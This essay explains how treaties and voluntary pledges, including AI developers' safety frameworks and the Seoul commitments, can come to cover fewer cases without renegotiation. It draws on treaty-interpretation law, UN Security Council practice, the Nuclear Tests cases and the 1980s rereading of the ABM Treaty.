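# How safety pledges and treaties come to cover less without being renegotiated

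## What a commitment covers and how its coverage can shrink

In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI explained the "intended meaning" of its safety policy in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new coding model. A reader could have taken the policy to require certain safeguards for every internally run model with a high level of hacking ability, but OpenAI wrote that it had meant only those that could also work on their own for long stretches.

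The policy kept its wording but, on the company's reading, applied to fewer models than that reader would have supposed. Treaties between states, industry codes and other public promises can shrink in much the same way, coming to cover less while the text stays in force without renegotiation. Sometimes this is evasion, but a party may also be correcting a drafting mistake or honestly stating what it had meant all along, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

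A commitment is a public promise to do or not do something. It can be legally binding, as a treaty is, or voluntary, as a company's pledge usually is. Its scope is the set of cases it applies to. Narrowing is any change that makes a commitment apply to fewer cases, whatever the motive.

### What fixes the scope

The scope of a commitment depends on whom it binds, what kind of object or activity it covers, what triggers the duty, where and when it applies, and what it leaves out. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a short voluntary text that sixteen AI companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, include terms on each of these.

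A commitment's coverage depends first on whom it binds. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties between states, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The Seoul text likewise opens with a list of its signatories. A developer that never signed can release anything without breaking the commitments, and a signatory could arguably remove its riskiest work from their coverage by handing it to an unlisted partner.

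A commitment's covered class is the kind of thing it regulates. AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a collection of AI policy documents, limits the companies' promises to "frontier AI". It defines this as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. Read literally, the definition could cover a model in spring and exclude it in autumn because competitors had overtaken it, even though the model was just as dangerous as before.

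A duty also needs a trigger, the condition that makes it apply. The Seoul signatories pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. If a company raises a threshold, fewer models could trigger the duty not to develop or deploy them, even though the Seoul text has not changed.

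A treaty ordinarily binds a state across its whole territory and does not apply to events before it entered into force, unless the parties intended otherwise. A company has no territory, but its pledge can similarly be limited to certain stages of a model's life, such as training or deployment. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when the promise covers training.

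Finally, exceptions often leave room to narrow what a commitment covers. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text doesn't specify who judges what is disproportionate, so each company decides for itself.

Coverage is only one of the things that can change in a promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety policies, counts a change to an undertaking as material if it alters at least one of six things: scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. A change of scope, trigger or actor can alter which cases a duty reaches. Changing "will test" to "may test" leaves the same models covered but asks less of the company for each one. A single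 revision can change both the coverage of a duty and its strength.

### An invented example: ten releases a year

Suppose a company promises to "test every new model before release" and makes ten releases a year. In the first year it tests all ten. In the second year it calls four of its ten releases experimental, reasoning that an experiment is not really a release, and three others updates, reasoning that an update is not a new model. It tests only the remaining three, though the wording of the promise has not changed.

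Coverage has fallen by 70 per cent, but the compliance rate, which is the share of owed tests that the company ran, has not changed. It was ten out of ten in the first year and three out of three in the second. An auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promise will report a perfect record both times. To notice the difference, the auditor has to count the releases for which the company believes it owes no test, and the company has little reason to publish that number.

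A count of models can overstate or understate how much the promise has shrunk. If the four experimental models are the most capable ones the company has built, the promise has lost far more than 70 per cent of its use. If the three updates only fix spelling mistakes in the menus, it has lost less, and perhaps nobody ever thought the promise covered such updates.

This second possibility matters because the figure of 70 per cent assumes that the promise originally covered all ten releases. The company may reply that it never did, that "new model" always meant a model trained from scratch, and that in the first year it tested more than it had to. If that is true, the promise has not narrowed. Disputes over narrowing tend to be about how many releases the promise covered at the start, and the wording alone may not settle that.

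### Breach, withdrawal and amendment

The same company could have cut its testing in other ways. It could have released seven models that it admitted were new and tested none of them. That would have been an open breach, because the pledge would still have covered all ten models. It could have announced that it would no longer test models before release, which would have been a public withdrawal. Or it could have amended the pledge to leave out experimental models, with the agreement of the people it had made the promise to. An agreed amendment may reduce the scope as much as relabelling does, but the others have consented to it and perhaps got something in return. With relabelling, the company still claims to be bound and to be complying, and nobody else has agreed to the change.

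For treaties these distinctions have legal consequences. Under the United Nations convention, a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. If the disputed conduct follows from a correct reading of the text, there is no breach and the other side has no such ground. A government therefore has good reason to describe its conduct as interpretation, and its critics have good reason to call it a violation. Companies and their critics do this too. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such exchange over the February 2026 model. Which new readings of a treaty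 are lawful depends on the rules of interpretation.

Withdrawing from a treaty can be slow, and it normally means leaving the whole treaty. A state may leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and in those cases it must give at least twelve months' notice. It can withdraw from a single article only if the treaty permits this or the other parties agree. A state that objects to one clause may therefore have no way to withdraw from that clause alone, but it can interpret the clause more narrowly and leave the rest of the treaty as it is.

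A state can lawfully reduce its own obligations under a treaty without the agreement of every other party in only one way, by making a reservation. This is a written statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions as they apply to that state. The state must communicate it to the other states, which may object. The treaty may forbid reservations, and even if it doesn't, a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The convention allows reservations only when a state signs or joins, so a government that later objects to a provision cannot use one.

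### Whose consent a change needs

"Without renegotiation" means one thing for a treaty and something rather different for a company's pledge.

The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The states negotiate and adopt a text, and each then consents to be bound by signature, by ratification (a further formal act of confirmation) or by some other agreed means. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith. Changing the text requires agreement again. Unless a treaty with many parties sets its own procedure, anyone proposing to amend it for all of them must notify every contracting state, and each has the right to take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating any amendment. An amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, so some states can be bound to each other by the old text and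 others by the new one.

Changing a treaty's terms requires the consent of the other parties. A state that narrows the treaty by itself gets the effect of such a change without asking them.

States also make political promises to one another that they do not mean to be legally binding. The other governments can complain, retaliate or stop cooperating, but they cannot invoke the law of treaties. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) reads like one of these promises. In it, leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm the importance" of international coordination, and its title describes it as a statement of intent. Such an arrangement has counterparties, as a treaty does, but no state has a legal right to insist on the amendment procedure.

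A company that publishes a pledge on its own website usually has no counterparty. The public may rely on the pledge, and governments may have asked for it, but none of them signed it, and the company can usually edit it without their permission. Such an edit is unilateral, but so was the original pledge, so that fact alone does little to show the edit was wrong. A stronger complaint would be that the company changed the terms without telling anyone, without good reason, or after others had come to depend on them.

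### AI safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The most important pledges of this kind in AI are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first companies began publishing frameworks that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

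Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If tests indicate that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must provide stronger protections against theft and misuse of the model. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve included provisions for updating the framework.

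Before May 2024, each company chose whether to publish such a document. At the Seoul summit that month, the British and South Korean governments obtained a joint promise from sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), those without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty as having published. According to its running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had not, while IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

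The result has two layers, the shared Seoul text and a framework that each company wrote itself and can rewrite. In the shared text, the signatories say that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they will explain any changes, and their reasons, in public updates. The Seoul text therefore allows a company to narrow its framework if it explains why, but the company must still keep the shared promises.

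Some of these documents now carry legal weight. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, Zhu notes, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days; signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office. These are duties to inform and explain. California holds a developer to its current framework, but the developer still decides what that framework contains. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law to Nolan as a low floor that requires a developer to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

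Nobody can show that a commitment has come to cover less without knowing what it covered when the company made it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve published frameworks, found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily determine whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would score 54 per cent on the assessment's scale, three times the median.

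### Five routes to a smaller scope

A party can narrow a commitment by giving its existing words a new meaning, as the United States did in the 1980s with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. It can keep the general rule but move particular things out of the class it covers, as has happened with drones, infant milks and AI models. It can stretch an exception until it allows much of what the rule was meant to stop, as critics say has happened with whaling under scientific research permits. It can read an unwritten condition into the text, so that a duty that seemed unconditional applies only when that condition is met. If the party is the commitment's sole author, as an AI company is of its safety framework, it can also rewrite the words.

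## When a new reading of a treaty is lawful

A state can lawfully change how it reads a treaty. Treaties contain general words, circumstances change, and governments sometimes find that they had misunderstood a clause. The law restricts how a state may reach its new reading and how much weight that reading has if the other parties disagree.

The basic rules are in Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations convention on treaties. The most detailed guide to applying them as a treaty ages is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). The Commission consists of legal experts the UN elects to codify and develop international law. The UN General Assembly welcomed the conclusions, but they are not a treaty. They describe Articles 31 and 32 as customary law, so the two articles also apply to states that never joined the convention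 and to treaties older than it.

### From the words to the meaning

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. For example, the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations makes an embassy's cars immune from "search, requisition, attachment or execution", and an interpreter may have to decide whether this stops the police from towing one that is blocking a road.

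Towing is not obviously any of the four acts on the list. Requisition means taking property for public use, while attachment and execution are ways of seizing it to satisfy a debt or judgment. The context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble, and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it. According to the preamble, diplomatic immunities exist so that embassies can do their work, not to benefit individuals. This is also evidence of the treaty's purpose, and it suggests that an embassy does not need a right to obstruct traffic. Good faith also limits how narrowly a city can read the list. A city that repeatedly towed an ambassador's car out of spite could hardly justify it on the grounds that the list does not mention towing.

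Article 31 also requires the interpreter to take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. Practice has largely settled the question of towing. The International Law Commission reports that governments usually protest when police stop and search diplomatic vehicles, but have generally accepted the towing of cars that break local parking laws. The immunity therefore covers less than a literal reading would suggest, without any amendment to the convention.

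Article 32 adds supplementary materials, chiefly the preparatory work (the drafts and records of the negotiation) and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may always use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A government that wants to narrow a treaty can often find a supporting remark in years of negotiating records, but under Article 32 that remark cannot displace a meaning that is otherwise clear.

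The Commission calls interpretation a "single combined operation" and does not rank the elements of Article 31, although courts usually begin with the treaty's wording. Two honest lawyers can therefore weigh the same materials differently, and a government that wants a smaller duty has some room to interpret the treaty that way.

### Why one party cannot settle the meaning

Every party has to interpret a treaty to apply it, but none has authority to interpret it for the others. Because the treaty rests on their common consent, its interpretation depends on evidence of their common understanding. Later practice counts fully under Article 31 only if it establishes an agreement that the parties know of and accept. Not every party has to take part in the practice, but those that don't must have accepted it.

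An interpreter may still consult the practice of one or several states as supplementary evidence under Article 32, but does not have to. In a case the tobacco company Philip Morris brought against Uruguay, the arbitrators remarked that giving one state's later statement substantial weight would be "quite novel" in investment arbitration.

Even a practice followed by many parties may not establish the agreement needed for a new reading. In a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over how the United States calculated anti-dumping duties, the European Communities argued that 76 members followed a different practice. The panel answered that this would prove only that a considerable number of members had taken a different approach from the United States. Because the parties must agree, neither a majority nor a lone dissenter can impose a new reading on the others.

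When a government adopts a narrow reading of a treaty and the other parties don't object, their silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances call for a reaction. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that Thailand had accepted a boundary on a French map by failing to object to it. Arbitrators in the *Beagle Channel* case of 1977 drew a similar inference from Argentina's silence while Chile openly exercised jurisdiction over disputed islands.

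But courts are slow to make this finding. The WTO's Appellate Body has held that "mere access to a published judgment" does not amount to accepting it. A practice the other side never learns of is even weaker evidence of acceptance. In a 1999 case between Botswana and Namibia over a river island, the International Court of Justice observed that Britain appeared never to have told Germany, the other party to the boundary treaty, about a British report on the island. By the same logic, a confidential legal opinion inside one ministry cannot create a shared understanding, however often the ministry acts on it. A government that learns of a narrow reading can prevent agreement by objecting, because there is no agreement while the parties' positions conflict.

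A state may also want to drop a broad understanding it has shared for years. In the Commission's view, good faith prevents a party from simply disavowing the legitimate expectations that a common interpretation has created. A clear disavowal makes the practice less significant from then on, but the earlier practice keeps its significance as evidence. Critics of the American rereading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would rely heavily on what the parties had said and done before it.

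Some treaties leave their parties a choice, so parties can act differently without disagreeing about what the treaty means. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides that medical units in certain armed conflicts "shall" display the red cross or an equivalent emblem. In Afghanistan, attackers singled out marked medical vehicles, and Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States decided to cover the emblems. The Commission thinks that such practice may confirm that states have some discretion in exceptional circumstances. On that reading, the duty to display the emblem applies in fewer cases than its wording suggests, but the people the rule protects are better off. The Commission has good reason to say only "may", because six governments are far from all the parties.

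### Telling interpretation from amendment

Article 39 of the convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Even when they all agree on a new reading, it matters whether they call it an interpretation or an amendment, because an amendment often has to go through a set procedure and, in many countries, through parliament. Governments could avoid both if they were able to rewrite a treaty by agreeing on what it had "always" meant.

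Article 40, with its rights of notice and participation, governs amendments meant for all the parties to a multilateral treaty. Article 41 lets some of the parties change the treaty among themselves, unless the treaty prohibits it. If the treaty doesn't address such changes, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or a provision essential to carrying out the treaty's purpose as a whole. The group must normally notify the other parties. Two states could use Article 41 to simplify the paperwork they owe each other. They would have a much harder time using it to exempt each other from a disarmament treaty, since every other party agreed to disarm on the understanding that those two would too.

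When parties agree on a reading or act on one together, the Commission presumes that they mean to interpret the treaty rather than amend or modify it. The presumption can be rebutted, but it makes it hard for a state to claim that years of lax compliance have repealed a clause. It also means that courts reluctant to find an amendment tend to broaden what they count as interpretation. The Commission accepts that an agreed interpretation may go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, and it concedes that the line between interpretation and amendment is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

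The Commission had earlier gone further in its draft of the Vienna Convention. Article 38 of that draft allowed practice to modify a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. At the Vienna conference in 1968, states voted to delete the article by 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions. Several understandably feared constitutional problems, since officials might turn a treaty into a different one years after a parliament had approved it. Many scholars have since argued that the vote left the question open and that customary law does allow modification by practice. International courts have mostly avoided endorsing that view. The WTO's Appellate Body has refused to accept interpretations that would modify an obligation, and WTO rules forbid dispute rulings that add to or diminish members' rights and duties.

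The scholars have a practical point, because formally amending a treaty with many members can be close to impossible. In a 2009 case on the international convention on child abduction, a judge of New Zealand's Court of Appeal called revising the text "simply impracticable" because so many states would have to agree, and concluded that interpretation had to keep up with social change. But the Commission observes that a treaty loses stability if informal practice can easily modify it, and that the case for respecting a treaty's own amendment procedure has grown stronger since the 1960s. It concludes that states and courts have not generally recognised modification by practice.

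This debate matters little for a government acting alone, because even the deleted article would have required the agreement of the parties.

### How an abstention stopped counting as a veto

The best-known example of practice departing from what a treaty appears to say is voting in the UN Security Council. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires non-procedural decisions to have nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The French text, which is equally authoritative, is more explicit and requires the votes of "all" the permanent members. Read literally, the article would let any of the five block a resolution by abstaining. Yet since the 1940s the Council has adopted resolutions on which a permanent member abstained.

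The International Court of Justice considered the question in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). The Security Council had asked what legal consequences followed for other states from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which it governed in defiance of the UN. South Africa objected that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained in the Council's vote on it.

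The court rejected the objection. It found that the Council's presidents, in their rulings, and its members, particularly the permanent ones, had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution. A permanent member that wanted to block a resolution only had to vote against it. The UN's members had generally accepted this procedure.

That argument depended on several features of the practice. The Council had followed it for more than two decades, in recorded votes that any government could inspect. The permanent members, whose veto was at stake, had taken part in it themselves. They could no longer veto a resolution by abstaining, but they could now distance themselves from one without blocking it. A state that interprets its own duty narrowly and leaves other states to bear the consequences is in a very different position.

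States had also had a good opportunity to object. An amendment in force from 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed from seven to nine. It changed this article but kept the phrase about concurring votes. The amendment also made the issue more serious. The old Council had only six non-permanent members, so a resolution needed the support of at least one permanent member. In the new Council, nine of the ten non-permanent members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. The court noted that the practice continued anyway.

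Portugal questioned the practice in 1966 and South Africa did so in 1970, each while contesting Council action that affected its own interests. By then the practice was about twenty years old and generally accepted, and the two objections did not change that.

The court avoided saying that the practice had amended the Charter. The French jurist Alain Pellet has read the opinion as implying a modification, whereas the International Law Commission stresses that the court never expressly recognised one. The Commission is also wary of deriving a general rule from the case, because the Charter sets up an organisation, and an organisation's own practice has a special role in interpreting its founding treaty. The Namibia opinion therefore gives a government only weak support for a surprising reading of an ordinary treaty, especially if the government adopted that reading recently.

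### Practice can make a treaty cover more

Shared practice can enlarge a duty as well. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 prohibits inhuman punishment, but its article on the right to life originally made an exception for the death penalty. European states gradually stopped executing people. By 2010, when the European Court of Human Rights decided *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom*, all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty in all circumstances, and all but three of the signatories had ratified it. The court found these figures and the consistent moratorium on executions "strongly indicative" that the states had amended the original article. It no longer thought the exception prevented it from treating the death penalty as inhuman punishment.

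This goes further than the International Court of Justice has gone, and the Commission takes it as a sign that some treaties allow modification by practice while others, like the WTO's, rule it out. Most of the states had also formally ratified a new instrument, a much bigger step than changing their practice.

Under the Commission's conclusions, later agreement and practice may either narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations. Anyone who approves of the European judgment will find it difficult to object to a narrower reading simply because the wording has stayed the same. A better objection is that the other parties never agreed to the narrower reading.

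### Promises a state makes alone

A state can make a binding promise without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere.

The International Court of Justice held in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), and in a parallel judgment for New Zealand, that France was bound by its public announcements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A state can legally bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. The court concluded that Australia had in effect obtained what it wanted, so nothing remained to decide.

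Four judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, disagreed with that last step in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*. They disputed the premise that Australia's only object was to stop the tests, and denied that its claim had become pointless. The majority did not have to rule on whether atmospheric testing was illegal. *Word Made Law*, a journal comment on the judgments, suggested that the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling.

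In its 1974 judgment, the court called for a narrow reading of any statement by which a state limits its own freedom of action, but it would not read into France's promise an arbitrary power to reconsider it. The promise's narrow scope mattered in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand asked the court to return to the case, and the court declined because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

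The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) generalise from this and similar cases. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific. If its scope is in doubt, one should read it narrowly, giving most weight to the text and then considering the context and circumstances. It creates no obligation for other states unless they have clearly accepted one. The principles are cautious partly because governments want to speak in public without fear of binding themselves by accident, a concern recorded in an earlier Commission report.

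A state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration once it has created an obligation. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

This favours narrow readings more than treaty law does. Article 31 has no general preference for the smaller duty, because reading one party's obligation narrowly gives another party less than it bargained for. Nobody bargained for a unilateral promise, so it seems fair to resolve doubts in favour of the state that made it, but only where the doubts are real. If France had announced in 1975 that "atmospheric" covered only explosions above a certain altitude, it would in substance have been revoking part of a clear promise, and it should have had to justify the change as a revocation.

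### Political arrangements and company pledges

These rules do not cover political arrangements between states, so a government can read a non-binding summit statement narrowly without satisfying Article 31. Such texts can still affect treaties indirectly. In a dispute between the United States and the United Kingdom over charges at Heathrow Airport, arbitrators treated a memorandum of understanding as a "potentially important aid to interpretation", although it created no rights of its own. A leader's promise at a summit could also conceivably bind a state if it were clear enough, as the French president's promise from Paris did, but the Seoul statement on AI safety science was far from such a promise.

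The convention and the Guiding Principles do not apply to company pledges, because companies are not states. If an AI developer decides that a threshold in its safety framework requires less than readers had thought, international law does not require it to show that anyone else shares that reading. Any legal constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a statute like California's.

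Critics of a company can still ask the questions used to decide whether a state's revocation is arbitrary: what the pledge said about later changes, who had relied on it, and what had changed since the company made it. The first will usually favour the company, because developers tend to reserve the right to update their frameworks. To answer the other two, the company needs evidence from outside its own text.

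## How the United States reread the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on American television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test missile defences that used new technology. Until then, American officials had told Congress and allied governments that the treaty banned such tests in space. The text had not changed since 1972, and the Soviet Union, the only other party, had not agreed to a new meaning.

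Commentators soon called McFarlane's version the "broad" interpretation and the older one the "narrow" or "restrictive" interpretation. These names are easy to get backwards, because the "broad" interpretation gave the two governments more freedom to test and so made the treaty's ban cover less. Even officials used the words inconsistently. The day after the broadcast, Paul Nitze called the older interpretation the "broader" one in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, because under it the ban covered more. By 1987 the administration was calling its own version the "legally correct interpretation". It is simpler to call them the traditional reading, which banned testing new kinds of missile defence in space, and the new reading, which allowed it.

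### The treaty and its disputed passages

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. To deter attack, each superpower relied on its ability to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. De Tar (1988) explains in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that a working defence would have weakened this deterrent and given the other side a reason to build more missiles. The two governments therefore agreed not to defend their whole territories and allowed each other only two small, fixed sites on land, later reduced to one. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

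In March 1983 Reagan announced that he wanted a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked at lasers, particle beams and small interceptors, many of them meant to be based in space. Whether the United States could test these weapons in space without breaking the treaty depended mainly on three short passages.

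Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It adds "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

In Article V(1) each party promises "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.

Agreed Statement D is one of seven statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day their leaders signed the treaty. It deals with ABM systems based on "other physical principles", meaning technology unlike that of 1972. If anyone creates such systems, the two sides will discuss and agree specific limits on them. The stated purpose is to ensure that the parties keep their obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows.

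*The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) points out that the two camps agreed about most of the treaty. A White House briefing paper printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987) sets out where they differed. The comparison below shows how each reading applies to a laser able to destroy long-range missiles.

| Activity | Traditional reading | New reading |
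|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing the laser from a fixed site on land | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed anywhere |
| Testing the laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying the laser | Banned without further agreement | Banned without further agreement |
| Testing a conventional interceptor missile in space | Banned | Banned |

### Sofaer's case for the new reading

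*SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986), an article in the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, traces the idea for the new reading to the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Abraham Sofaer, a judge who had recently become the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for it. He studied the treaty and the classified American records of the negotiations, and defended the new reading before a House subcommittee on 22 October 1985.

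Sofaer's argument starts with the definition of "ABM system" in Article II. If the term meant anything that can shoot down a long-range missile, the drafters could have stopped after saying so. Instead they added "currently consisting of" and a list of 1972 equipment. Sofaer concluded that an ABM system must both do this job and consist of the listed kinds of component. Irish thought this reading strained the wording a little, because the text has no "and" between the two parts. But he also noticed that the drafters could have covered future technology more easily, by writing "including" or by saying that the definition applied to new as well as current technology.

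Agreed Statement D is by far the best evidence for the new reading. If the treaty's articles already covered lasers, then Article III banned deploying them, with narrow exceptions, and Article V banned putting them in space, so Statement D would have added almost nothing. Lawyers are reluctant to conclude that two governments negotiated a provision for no reason, and most of the other agreed statements did add something, such as a minimum distance of 1,300 kilometres between a country's two permitted sites. If the parties needed Statement D to stop each other deploying lasers, the articles presumably did not cover lasers. In that case Article V's ban on testing did not cover them either, and Statement D restricts only deployment.

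The negotiating history seemed to support this reading. The United States had wanted strict controls on future technology, and the Soviet Union had resisted them. A joint working group provisionally agreed that Article V covered what negotiators called "exotic" systems, but both governments still had to approve that understanding. The Soviet side refused American wording that would have banned deploying any other device to do the work of interceptors, launchers and radars, saying it wanted no provisions on exotic systems. That objection would have made little sense if the Soviets had already accepted a complete ban on testing such systems in space. The Soviet side later proposed the language that became Statement D.

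Sofaer's last argument was that a treaty binds each party only to what both accepted. If the Soviet Union had accepted a ban on deploying new technology but not on testing it, the United States could never have enforced a testing ban against Moscow and had no reason to observe one itself. On this account, the new reading corrected an old American mistake. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) said earlier American statements had reflected "more our hopes" than what the two sides had agreed.

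Irish had only the public evidence, and he accepted that the treaty's articles alone would probably favour the traditional reading. When he also considered Statement D and the published accounts of the negotiations, he found the new reading more plausible.

### How well the case holds up

Statement D's own wording weakens the textual argument. It refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would be a contradiction if an ABM system had to consist of 1972 technology by definition. Harbour also argues from the comma before "currently consisting of", since a comma there normally introduces extra information rather than a restriction. She admits that this is a very fine point. A better argument, which she takes from the treaty's American legal adviser John Rhinelander, is that the word "currently" would be unnecessary unless the components of an ABM system could change.

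Statement D also gives its purpose as helping to fulfil an obligation in Article III, which makes little sense unless Article III already applied to the new systems. On this reading, the statement repeats part of the treaty, but it also sets out how the parties could later agree to permit such systems. Negotiators who had met resistance on future technology might well have wanted the ban on deployment confirmed separately. Sofaer was right that the drafting is awkward. But to conclude that the treaty allowed the testing of lasers in space, he had to read "ABM systems" more narrowly in Article V than in Statement D, and he had little textual basis for doing so.

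The treaty's purpose also counts against the new reading, though less decisively than some critics claimed. The new reading still banned deployment, so it did not permit the nationwide defence that Article I forbids. But a country that has fully tested a weapon can deploy it quickly and perhaps secretly. Biden and Ritch (1989) say in *The Treaty Power* that the negotiators had banned development and testing for this reason. Their account is partisan, since Joseph Biden led part of the Senate's opposition to the new reading and John Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, but their reasoning on this point is easy to check.

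Rhinelander added that the new reading would have been an absurd bargain for Moscow. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at producing conventional missile defences, while the United States had more potential in exotic ones. He could not believe that Soviet leaders would have accepted a permanent ban on testing conventional defences in space and on other mobile platforms while leaving the Americans free to test exotic ones. Irish gives a good answer, which is that Soviet leaders were the ones who resisted limits on exotic systems, whatever they ought to have wanted.

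Most of the American negotiators rejected Sofaer's account of what they had agreed. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, said the new reading would make the treaty a dead letter. Nitze was the notable exception, though Biden and Ritch report that he too had supported the traditional reading until October 1985.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from early 1987 shows Nitze and Rhinelander trying to settle what the Soviets had agreed to. Rhinelander recalled that the working group, led by Sidney Graybeal for the Americans and Viktor Karpov for the Soviets, had agreed that Article V covered both current and new technologies. Nitze replied that Karpov had said only that it covered "future systems", which might have meant future versions of the old technology. Nitze had recently gone through the record and found nothing that clearly showed Soviet agreement to keep exotic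 systems on fixed sites. Rhinelander was relying on memory and had not looked at the documents for fifteen years.

This exchange supports one of Sofaer's premises, that the Soviet Union may never have clearly accepted the American position on testing exotic systems. But it does not show that the Soviet Union rejected that position, let alone that the two sides agreed to allow such tests. The negotiating record also had a limited legal role, because it could not override a treaty meaning that was otherwise clear. Much of the American record consisted of internal memoranda that the Soviet side had never seen, which could show what American officials thought but could hardly prove a shared understanding.

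Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, examined the classified record himself and published his analysis in parts in the spring of 1987. He disputed both of Sofaer's factual claims: that the negotiators had failed to get Soviet agreement to the traditional reading, and that the Senate's 1972 proceedings supported the new reading or were at least ambiguous. Nunn conceded that the negotiating record had some ambiguities, but he did not think they were serious enough to show that the Nixon administration had made one agreement with Moscow and presented a different one to the Senate.

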